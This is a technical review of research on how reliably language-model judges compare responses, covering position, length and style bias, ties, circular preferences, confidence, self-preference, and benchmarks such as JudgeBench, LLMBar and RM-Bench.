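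Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect with eight language models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. The judges differed widely in how they settled uncertain cases. When a judge chose the negative rating in the fluency task, the chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice. But when judges were compared with human response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

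Those human response sets are partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various rates at which people would have accepted another answer. The experiments show that forced choice can seriously misrank judges, but how often this happens in practice depends on how people would really have answered. The tasks involved rating single items, although the same reasoning applies to pairs.

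They recommend a clearly defined tie option for pairwise comparisons. Without a definition, a rater could take "tie" to mean that the responses are equally good or that the choice depends on the reader. People still disagreed often in MultiPref, which offered ties. If an evaluator already has forced choices, collecting response sets for a small sample can recover much of the missing information. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways worked almost as well as response sets for every item.

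### Testing the judge against a held-out person

Averages can hide where a judge falls short of people. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a task in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another. Across all items, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between the human majority and the majority label from repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, human alpha was 1.00 and the judge's was 0.83. On the most divided 16%, human alpha was 0.04 and the judge's was 0.37. The judge seemed to match people overall only because its alpha was higher than theirs on the items that divided them. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in MT-Bench preferences.

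Some of this pattern comes from the method. The items were sorted by whether people agreed, so those same people must score 1.00 on the unanimous items and poorly on the divided ones. Random labels can seem to do reasonably well on the divided items, because when two people choose different responses, a random choice always matches one of them. A sixth person whose vote wasn't used to sort the items would provide a fairer comparison.

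*ACORN* (2024), a study of ratings for commonsense explanations, comes closer. It replaced a randomly chosen human rater with a language model and checked whether agreement within the group fell, so the model was compared with the other raters in the same way as the person it replaced. GPT-4o and two other models maintained or improved agreement on most criteria.

The same approach would work for close pairs. With four human votes per pair, as in MultiPref, an evaluator can hold out one vote and use the other three to form a majority and estimate the quality gap. The evaluator then takes the pairs whose gaps fall within a narrow range and measures how often the held-out person and the AI judge each match the majority, using the same pairs and the same rule for ties for both. Repeating this with each person held out in turn makes the result less dependent on any one rater.

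The held-out raters should resemble the people whose preferences the judge is meant to reproduce. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that in SummEval, a set of rated summaries, agreement among experts (alpha) ranged from 0.398 for relevance to 0.798 for consistency, while agreement between experts and crowdworkers never exceeded 0.247. A judge that disagreed with crowdworkers on those summaries might still agree well with experts.

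The votes should also come from the same period, at least if raters can reject both responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes for one model over the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so older choices between A and B may still be usable.

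On very close pairs, the held-out person's score may be a low standard for a judge. If all four people pick the better response 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the held-out person will match the majority of the other three on 53% of pairs. A judge that also scores 53% does as well as a person, but a judge that always picked the better response would score only 65%.

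## What does a judge do when it cannot tell two responses apart?

A judge that is right on half of a set of close pairs may be guessing, or it may be choosing whichever response comes first or is longer. To help distinguish these habits, an evaluator can run the judge again on exactly the same prompt, and also with the two responses swapped. The table shows how often a judge would repeat its verdict in each test if it could not tell the responses apart and always used the same rule.

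| What the judge falls back on | Same verdict when repeated | Same verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| A random choice | 50% | 50% |
| The response shown first | 100% | 0% |
| The longer response | 100% | 100% |
| A tie | 100% | 100% |

When a judge chooses at random, its choices average out to an even split over many runs, which is a fair description of a near-tie, and over many pairs they favour no particular kind of response. A judge that follows a fixed rule makes the same choice on every run, so repetition does not average out its bias. Running the judge with the responses in both orders cancels a preference for the first response, because each response has the advantage once, but it does not remove a preference for longer responses. Neither repeating the run nor swapping the order can distinguish a judge that always chooses the longer response from one that is always right, because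 both would make the same choice every time.

### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues found that most of their judges favoured the first response. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied this position bias in *Judging the Judges*, using 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations, and ruled out chance as the explanation. The bias varied considerably between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the quality gap between the responses but only weakly on the length of the prompt's parts.

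A small addition to the Bradley-Terry model shows why the gap matters so much. Let b be a bonus that the judge gives to the first response:

chance of choosing the first response = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_first − s_second + b))

A fixed bonus for the first response affects close pairs much more than clear ones. With b = 0.85, the judge chooses the first of two equal responses 70% of the time. If the second response is slightly better, so that an unbiased judge would choose it 60% of the time, this judge chooses it only 39% of the time and so usually chooses the worse response. If an unbiased judge would choose the second response 98% of the time, this judge still chooses it 95% of the time.

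*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how judges handle easy and hard pairs. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions, each with an easy set and a hard set of six answers. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy sets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash alone wrote the hard ones. The judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. All of them did worse on the hard sets, with about 200% more inconsistency, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were no more consistent, and contradicted themselves on 33% of pairs in complex tasks.

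Feng and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the hard answers were closer to each other. A reward model's scores for them varied less relative to their average, and people took 10.4 minutes per comparison, compared with 7.3 for the easy set. Neither is conclusive. The hard answers all come from a capable model, so their average score is probably higher, which would lower the relative variation even if the scores were just as spread out. They may also take longer to read because they are longer than the answers from the small models in the easy set.

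SAGE's measure counts random changes in verdict as well as changes caused by the order of the responses. Only a very high rate can show that order had an effect. If order had no effect and each verdict were an independent draw from A, B or tie, conflicts could not exceed two thirds. In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, Llama3-8B gave conflicting verdicts on 76.2%, so order must have influenced it. The 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could come from either source.

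The direction of the conflicts is more informative, because a judge guessing at random would pick the first position in both orders about as often as the second. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the average judge picked the first position in both orders on 16.4% of comparisons of overall quality and the second on 5.4%. At least 11 percentage points of this inconsistency therefore reflect a preference for the first position. For truthfulness the figures were 13.1% and 2.4%, but for naturalness they were 13.2% and 8.6%, so more of the inconsistency there could be random.

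### Repeated runs

A judge can also change its verdict when it repeats the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times on each of 29 pairs, chosen so that both responses were good. The flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict on a pair, averaged 13.6%. A minority of pairs accounted for most of the instability. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight pairs above 20%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on a reasoning question; a rate above 50% was possible because judges could also declare a tie.

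Two runs of the same judge on the same pair disagree more often than the flip rate suggests. If a judge chooses A in 80% of runs and B in the rest, its flip rate is 20%, but two runs will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The same calculation on Yagubyan's figures for each pair gives an average disagreement rate of at least 18% for each of the two judges.

Some of these flips may come from position bias, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses between runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output each time, reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in OpenAI's service, but changes of order could also cause them. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

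The study does not establish that flips become more frequent as the gap between two responses narrows. All 29 pairs were meant to be close, and Yagubyan divided them into easy and hard by their flip rates. The hard pairs averaged a flip rate of 23.6% and the easy pairs 2.9%, largely because they were sorted that way.

The judges also scored each response on its own 50 times. Their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet on many pairs they chose the same winner in every run. Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison can turn weak or non-existent differences into apparent winners. The statistical test behind this claim only shows that neither set of 29 responses scored significantly higher overall. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so 50 scores per response are enough to distinguish a difference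 of about a quarter of a point on a single pair from noise. The judge may therefore have detected small differences in some of the pairs where it always chose the same winner.

High repeatability can also be misleading, because a judge that keeps choosing the same position will repeat its verdicts almost perfectly as long as the order of the responses stays the same. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge they tested, at 0.992, but was also among the most biased by position. Its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest.

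### Length and style

To test for length bias, researchers can lengthen a response without improving it. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo lengthened the worse answer to factual questions, and the judges compared the pair again. *OffsetBias* (2024) grouped existing pairs by relative length instead. For the judge it tested, length began to matter when the bad response was more than twice as long as the good one.

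People like longer responses too, so a fair test of a judge has to account for their preference. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than human raters did and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. Removing three judges with low validity raised the average difference from +4.7 to +6.5 points, so poor judges do not necessarily favour longer responses more than good ones do.

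*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* tested the effects of length and style by rewriting search passages without changing their meaning. Summarising a passage consistently lowered its relevance label. Expanding it raised labels that had started low, but could lower those of highly relevant passages. Active and passive versions received almost the same labels.

These studies don't sort their pairs by quality gap, so they don't show whether length matters mainly when two responses are close in quality. A fixed bonus for the longer response would mostly affect close pairs, as the bonus for first position does. But a bonus that grows with the difference in length could also lead a judge to pick a clearly worse response. To test this, a study would need to compare close pairs with clear ones that have the same differences in length.

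### Ties

A judge could avoid all these fallbacks by declaring a tie, but some judges rarely do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 judged 5,103 single-turn contests from Search Arena, where visitors compare models that can search the web. It declared ties in 4.25% of them, while visitors called 20.5% a tie and said both responses were bad in another 11.4%.

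The published counts also give a rough estimate of how often GPT-4.1 called a tie when visitors had no preference. Visitors preferred one response in 3,475 contests. GPT-4.1 agreed with them in 2,298 of these and chose the opposite response in 1,102, which leaves about 75 ties. If it called about 217 ties in all, about 142 were among the 1,628 contests where visitors had no preference. It therefore named a winner in about 91% of those contests and called a tie in 9%, compared with 2% when visitors had a preference. The judge in *Diverging Preferences* named a winner in fewer than half of the pairs that most people had called ties.

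The instructions may partly explain why GPT-4.1 declared so few ties. They allowed a tie only when two responses cited the same sources and contained nearly identical information, so two equally useful answers from different sources would not qualify, nor would two bad answers with different faults.

The gap between GPT-4.1's 4.25% and the tie rates of 24% to 45% in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* is mostly a difference in what the two studies counted. The four small open models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* had no tie option, and the study recorded a tie whenever a model's choice changed with the order of the passages. This happened more often on harder pairs, but also on nearly a third of the pairs that set one of the best passages against an irrelevant one. GPT-4.1 saw each pair in only one order, so similar contradictions would not have appeared in its results.

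Most of those recorded ties cannot have been random guesses. On the 2019 passages, Qwen-3-8B changed its choice when the passages were swapped on 45.4% of pairs, and chose the worse passage in both orders on 4.0%. If order had no effect and each choice were an independent draw, that many changes would mean choosing the worse passage both times on at least 12% of pairs. The lower observed rate means the model was often following the order.

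Adding a tie option may not help. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that position bias increased when they let their judges declare ties (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*).

### Circles

When three responses are compared in pairs, the verdicts can form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking fits all three verdicts. Coin tosses would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are circular.

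Xu and colleagues looked for circles in the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. For each instruction, they had the judge compare the outputs of three models in both orders, then averaged its preferences. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts did not fit any ranking.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
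| All three far apart | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| One far ahead of two close models | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Two close models far ahead of one | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

Each row covers only one trio, but Xu and colleagues also tested trios from a pool of 20 models, and GPT-4-Turbo's circles were again most common where the models were closest. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was near that of a coin toss whether the models were close or far apart. They suspect that it could not distinguish the outputs even when the models were far apart. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed with the order of the responses.

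Random errors alone would make circles (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A) more common among close models. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C equally often, the Bradley-Terry model predicts circles on about 22% of trios. If both rates are 90%, it predicts 2%. Position bias also contributes. Xu and colleagues found far more circles on instructions where the order of the responses affected a verdict. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some circles in which all three verdicts stayed the same when the responses were swapped.

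A judge can produce those circles without making any random errors, if it weighs several criteria. Suppose it prefers whichever response is better on two of three:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Depth | C | A | B |

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A if A beats B on accuracy and depth, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and depth. This cycle cannot happen if one response is best on every criterion, so it is more likely when the responses are close overall. Feng and colleagues propose a related explanation, situational preference, in which the judge applies different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. In support, they report that having the judge write its own criteria reduced contradictions between orders by 16.1%.

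Ties can also make a ranking inconsistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts violated transitivity in 15.22% of the sets of responses checked. In most violations across the paper's tests, the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. This can be reasonable. If a judge can detect only gaps of at least one point, and the responses are worth 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8, it should tie each neighbouring pair but prefer the best to the worst. However, Wang and colleagues also recorded a tie when the judge's verdict changed after the two responses were swapped, so some of these cases may come from position bias.

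### Confidence

If a judge's confidence were lower on close pairs, an evaluator could set those verdicts aside. A language model assigns a probability to each possible word, including the A or B of its verdict, and researchers often use that probability as a measure of confidence. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, this probability was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts. On the 2019 passages, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.981 when right and 0.978 when wrong, and Qwen-3-8B averaged 0.974 when right and 0.946 when wrong. On about 75% of the pairs where a model's verdict changed when the order of the responses was reversed, its confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders.

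The probability a judge assigns to its verdict measures only how likely it is to repeat that verdict on the same prompt. A judge that always chooses the first response can therefore assign a probability near 1 to opposite verdicts when the responses are swapped. High probabilities for both verdicts are a sign of a systematic fallback, because a judge that guessed at random would have probabilities near 0.5.

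The paper's conclusion that confidence is useless as a signal of reliability is stronger than its averages support. Qwen-3-8B's confidence averaged 97.4% on right verdicts and 94.6% on wrong ones. A confidence threshold very close to 100% might still filter out some errors, although it would miss many.

Asking the judge how close the pair is may work better. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) had three models compare questions about investment research and decide which would take an analyst more effort to answer. The models also rated each margin as close, clear or very clear. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the order of the questions in 20,000 pairs and counted how often the winner changed.

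| Margin stated by the judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 27% | 33% | 44% |
| Clear | 12% | 17% | 28% |
| Very clear | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| All pairs | 11% | 14% | 21% |

All three judges were much less stable on the pairs they had rated as close. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its winner least often, but it declared the most ties, which may explain part of its stability. The judges were comparing the difficulty of questions, so their margins might be less informative about the quality of responses.

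A judge's stated margin can miss pairs with a subtle error, as the criterion votes in *SESSE* can. A judge that has overlooked the error may rate its verdict as very clear whichever response comes first.

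## How does JudgeBench test judges on right and wrong answers that look alike?

Catching a judge that confidently overlooks an error requires pairs of responses in which the correct one does not depend on anyone's preference. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 such pairs, built from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems.

One pair concerns a communication channel that adds random noise to a signal. The task is to find the channel's capacity in bits when its output power is limited to 2 and the noise power is 1. One response uses 2 as the signal power and gets ½ log₂(1 + 2), or about 0.79. But the output power includes the noise, so the signal power can be at most 1, and the other response correctly gets ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5. Both responses use the correct formula and explain each step, and they differ only in the value they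 use for the signal power.

### Why human votes are a poor guide

Someone who has never studied information theory could compare little besides the presentation of those two responses. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers short of time tend to choose the response that is longer or seems more plausible. They propose that a judge first check whether each response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both pass. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2" because it at least attempts an answer, but a response that says Madrid is better still, even if it is clumsily written.

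Tan and colleagues did not test people on their pairs, so the claim that crowdworkers would fail on them is plausible but unproven. A human test by Feng and colleagues offers some indirect support. They gave the two orders of each pair to different graduate students, whose verdicts on complex tasks contradicted each other 33% of the time. If each of those pairs had one correct verdict, at least one student was wrong in every disagreement, so the students' average accuracy was at most about 83%. It could have been much lower, since two students who agree can both be wrong.

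### Building the pairs

Tan and colleagues started with questions that have known answers that can be checked automatically. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each, covering 14 disciplines. The reasoning and mathematics questions come from LiveBench, and the programming problems come from LiveCodeBench.

GPT-4o then answered each question several times. For MMLU-Pro, it wrote five responses to each of 1,400 questions. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o had answered it both correctly and incorrectly, which left 347. From these they chose 11 pairs at random in each discipline, for 154 knowledge pairs in total. The same process produced 98 pairs in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding.

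Keeping only questions with mixed results selects those on which GPT-4o is unsure. If it is right with probability p on each of five independent attempts, the chance that a question survives is:

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that five sampled answers include both a correct and an incorrect one is 94% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.9 and 5% when p is 0.99. Tan and colleagues reason that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

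However, this process doesn't check how hard the error is to see. A mistake that GPT-4o makes in two of five attempts might be obvious to a stronger model. The pairs are therefore likely to be hard to tell apart for GPT-4o and judges of similar ability, but not necessarily for stronger ones.

Some responses failed the automatic check only because of their format. The MMLU-Pro prompt told GPT-4o to repeat its chosen letter five times, and on a question about jaw muscles it chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi". If this response had been used as the incorrect one in a pair, a judge could have earned the point by spotting the typo, while a judge that considered both responses correct would have lost it. Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers, and dropped every response on which it disagreed with the automatic check. The two checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro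 responses.

### Why both responses come from one model

JudgeBench takes the correct and incorrect responses from the same model, although using two models would have been easier. With two models, the weaker one's errors may be easy to spot, and a judge could learn to recognise the stronger one's style instead of checking the answer. Judges also tend to favour responses they wrote themselves, and this bias would be hard to separate from accuracy if the two responses came from different models.

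Using GPT-4o for both responses removes most of these cues. The correct responses average 562 tokens (words and word fragments) and the incorrect ones 561, so choosing the longer response is unlikely to help a judge. These equal averages don't establish Tan and colleagues' conclusion that their method effectively mitigates length bias. The two responses in a pair can still differ in length, and a judge that prefers longer responses will sometimes choose a wrong answer because it is longer.

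### Scoring and chance

JudgeBench gives each judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. The judge earns a point if it chooses the correct response both times, or once with a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong.

Under this rule, most kinds of guessing score well below 50%. A judge that guesses at random has to pick the correct response twice, which happens on 25% of pairs. One that always chooses the first response contradicts itself on every pair and scores 0%. Only a judge with a stable but arbitrary preference, such as for a certain turn of phrase, would score 50%.

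For each rule, the last column of the table shows how many pairs a judge would have to get right on their merits to score 50% overall if it used that rule on the rest.

| What the judge does when it cannot tell | Score if it can never tell | Pairs it must really judge to score 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | 25% | 33% |
| Picks A, B or a tie at random | 33% | 25% |
| Picks the first response | 0% | 50% |
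| Declares a tie | 0% | 50% |
| Follows a stable but arbitrary preference | 50% | 0% |

Tan and colleagues label the 50% line "random guess". A judge that scores 50% could be unable to tell any of the responses apart, or it could judge half the pairs reliably and choose by position on the rest. Swapping the responses creates a new prompt, so a judge that cannot tell them apart may choose differently for no good reason. This can happen even at temperature zero, the setting used for most of the judges, where choices are not random.

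One judge, which the AI developer Skywork trained from Llama-3.1-8B, shows how misleading the line can be. It scored 53.4%, never declared a tie, and contradicted itself on 18.9% of pairs, so it must have chosen the wrong response in both orders on the remaining 27.7%. It was right in both orders almost twice as often as it was wrong in both, which is very unlikely to happen by chance over 350 pairs.

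Reward models score each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect them and their chance level is 50%. Tan and colleagues found that reward models generally outperformed AI judges, but the scoring rule may account for much of that lead. Skywork's reward model, trained from the same Llama model as its judge, scored 62.3%. If the judge saw each pair once in a random order, it would average half a point on the pairs where it contradicts itself. With that credit, it would score 62.9%.

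### The results in 2024

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have since scored much higher. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.4% for one recent open model, although that model scored the responses directly and was tested on a larger set of pairs.

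In 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when prompted only to choose a response, and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer before comparing the responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% with the second prompt, the best result among models without extended reasoning. Five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%.

Tan and colleagues also ran five judges on older benchmarks with the same prompt and scoring rule. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 79.5% on MT-Bench, so the strict treatment of contradictions cannot alone explain their lower scores on JudgeBench. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.2% on FairEval and 66.5% on LLMEval², hardly better than on JudgeBench. Those two benchmarks use human labels, so low scores on them may partly reflect disagreement among people, whereas JudgeBench's labels come from answer keys and tests.

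Eight of the ten judges fine-tuned for evaluation scored below 50%. Many of their failures were ties or unusable verdicts rather than wrong choices. PandaLM called a tie in 479 of 700 comparisons and scored 13.1%. One version of Prometheus 2 gave no usable verdict in 246 of 700, and sometimes wrote "10/10" instead of choosing a response. PandaLM and JudgeLM could read only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues cut off the beginnings of long responses, which kept the final answers but removed some of the working.

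Mistral-7B, a small model without this special training, did even worse. With the plain prompt, it chose the first response in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7.4%. With the longer prompt, which allowed ties, it declared a tie in 618 of 700 and scored almost the same, 6.6%.

### Judging one's own answers

GPT-4o wrote the responses, and questions were kept only if it answered them both correctly and incorrectly, so the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues repeated the process with responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude gave both correct and incorrect answers to 233 of the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 347 for GPT-4o, and the new set has 270 pairs.

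| Judge | Score on GPT-4o's pairs | Score on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 36.7% | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.3% | 45.2% | −7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% | −19.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 19.5 points when it judged its own responses, while the other judges' scores fell by about four points on average. The new set has a larger share of knowledge pairs, but the change in subjects would have lowered Claude's score by only about half a point if its accuracy in each subject had stayed the same.

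The result also casts doubt on Claude's lead over GPT-4o in the main results, where GPT-4o judged its own responses and Claude did not. Each model judged its own responses in one of the two sets, and their averages across both sets are almost identical, at 55.3% for GPT-4o and 54.6% for Claude. Tan and colleagues interpret the lower scores on Claude's pairs as a sign that Claude reasons better and makes errors that are harder to detect, which may be true but doesn't make it the better judge.

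Tan and colleagues say that this bias affects only the model that generated the responses, but they tested no model closely related to GPT-4o. A judge trained on GPT-4o's outputs might make the same mistakes and do unusually badly on the same pairs.

### Small subsets and wrong labels

With 350 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. For the 42 coding pairs, the margin is about 15 points, and each pair changes the score by 2.4 points. Four of the five reward models scored exactly 50% on coding, and the fifth got two more pairs right. Tan and colleagues checked the knowledge subset by expanding it from 154 pairs to 770. Six judges kept the same ranking, but GPT-4o's score fell from 50.7% to 46.5%. The researchers did not run a similar check on the smaller subsets.

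Some of JudgeBench's labels are probably wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models on JudgeBench and six other benchmarks. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones, so they flagged items where stronger models matched the label less often. They flagged 14 of 97 knowledge pairs from JudgeBench and 7 of 144 pairs in the other three subjects. Errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key are a likely source, because JudgeBench takes its knowledge labels from that key.

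If all 14 flagged labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 86% on those knowledge pairs. But a flagged label may still be correct, because stronger models can agree on a plausible but incorrect answer, as Land and Bikel suspect happened with several expert-written science questions. JudgeBench was meant to include such answers, so some of the flagged pairs may be among its best tests of a judge.

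The format check also missed some cases. In one mathematics pair that Land and Bikel describe, both responses solve a circle problem correctly and choose the right option, but neither repeats that option's letter five times. A judge has no mathematical reason to prefer either response.

Even when a JudgeBench label is correct, it applies only to the final answer. The MMLU-Pro prompt told GPT-4o to guess if it couldn't work out the answer, so a response can reach the right letter through bad reasoning. A judge that preferred the other response because of that reasoning would be marked wrong. JudgeBench also excludes questions without a checkable answer, such as requests for advice, where a response may be mostly right but contain one harmful error.

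### Ageing questions and contamination

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench were designed to keep test questions out of models' training data, and LiveBench regularly releases new questions to do this. JudgeBench lost that protection when its selection was fixed in 2024. A model trained since then may have seen the questions, the answers or even the pairs themselves, so its score could partly reflect memory. Tan and colleagues suspected the same problem in RewardBench, where the best model had reached 97% on the reasoning pairs.

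Wrong labels can help detect such contamination, because a model that has memorised a benchmark will reproduce its errors. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged on four preference benchmarks, including JudgeBench, compared with 38% for similar reward models. They could not inspect its training data, and they note that tuning a model too closely to public benchmarks could produce the same pattern without any leak. Only a small share of the flagged items came from JudgeBench, so the pooled figure is weak evidence about contamination of that benchmark in particular.

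## What do other hard benchmarks show about where judges fail?

JudgeBench tests whether judges can spot a wrong final answer. Other benchmarks test whether judges choose an attractive response that answers the wrong question, overlook a false statement in well-formatted text, or accept a claim that a source document doesn't support.

### Attractive answers that ignore the request

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses in which only one does what the user asked. They checked every pair by hand, and expert annotators agreed on 94% of them, so few can be near-ties.

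A hundred of the pairs come from existing preference datasets. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the wrong response tends to look better. For the largest group, the researchers paired a small model's answer to the user's instruction with a more polished answer to a similar but different instruction. They also ran ChatGPT-based judges on the candidate pairs and discarded those that most of the verdicts got right. ChatGPT's accuracy on the adversarial pairs was below chance, which is unsurprising given this selection.

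GPT-4's results are more informative because the filtering did not use GPT-4. With a plain prompt, it scored 93.5% on the ordinary pairs and 73.1% on the adversarial ones. It chose the same response in both orders on 89.0% of the adversarial pairs. These figures imply that its choice changed with the order on 11% of the adversarial pairs and was wrong in both orders on about 21%, so most of its errors did not depend on the order.

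GPT-4 made some of these errors because it gave too little weight to whether a response followed the instruction. When Zeng and colleagues added a few rules to the prompt, such as checking first whether a response honestly carries out the instruction, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose to 80.8%. GPT-4 could apparently already detect that many of the polished responses did not do what was asked.

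### False statements in better formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies content and style separately. In one example, a reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct description of the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

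The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote almost all the correct and incorrect responses outside the safety section. For chat, the researchers had it insert factual errors into correct responses, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, as in JudgeBench. They produced three versions of every response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

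Each prompt therefore allows nine comparisons. In the three normal ones, both responses have the same style. In the three easy ones, the right response is more detailed or better formatted, and in the three hard ones, the wrong response is more detailed or better formatted.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
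| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork's reward model had the best average, 70.1%, but it scored 46.6% on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the better style. Guessing would score 50%, so style slightly outweighed correctness. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code, the model scored only 28.4% and 30.7%, so it must have been systematically choosing the better-looking wrong answer.

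Liu and colleagues present 46.6% as the state of the art when style interferes, but other models did better on the hard comparisons, including SOLAR, a chat model that reached 69.4%. SOLAR did worse on the easy comparisons, so it seems to have the opposite bias and favour plainer responses. A model can therefore score well on the hard comparisons because it favours short responses. The normal score is a better measure of sensitivity to content, and the model with the best average score still got a quarter of the normal comparisons wrong.

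### Claims that have to match a source

Judges of systems that summarise documents or answer questions from them have to check responses against a text that may be thousands of words long. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs, to test this. The judge applies four criteria in order of priority. It first decides whether refusing to answer is appropriate, then compares how faithful the responses are to the text, how complete they are, and how concise. Each pair differs mainly on one criterion. The labels come from existing human annotations or from models told to write a worse response.

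A judge must choose correctly in both orders of the two responses, so random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's o1, the best judge tested, averaged 55.3%, but its scores varied widely across the benchmark's eight parts.

| What separates the two responses | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One refuses, although the text has the answer | 96.0% | – |
| One refuses, because the text lacks the answer | 48.4% | – |
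| Faithfulness | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Completeness | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 27.0% |

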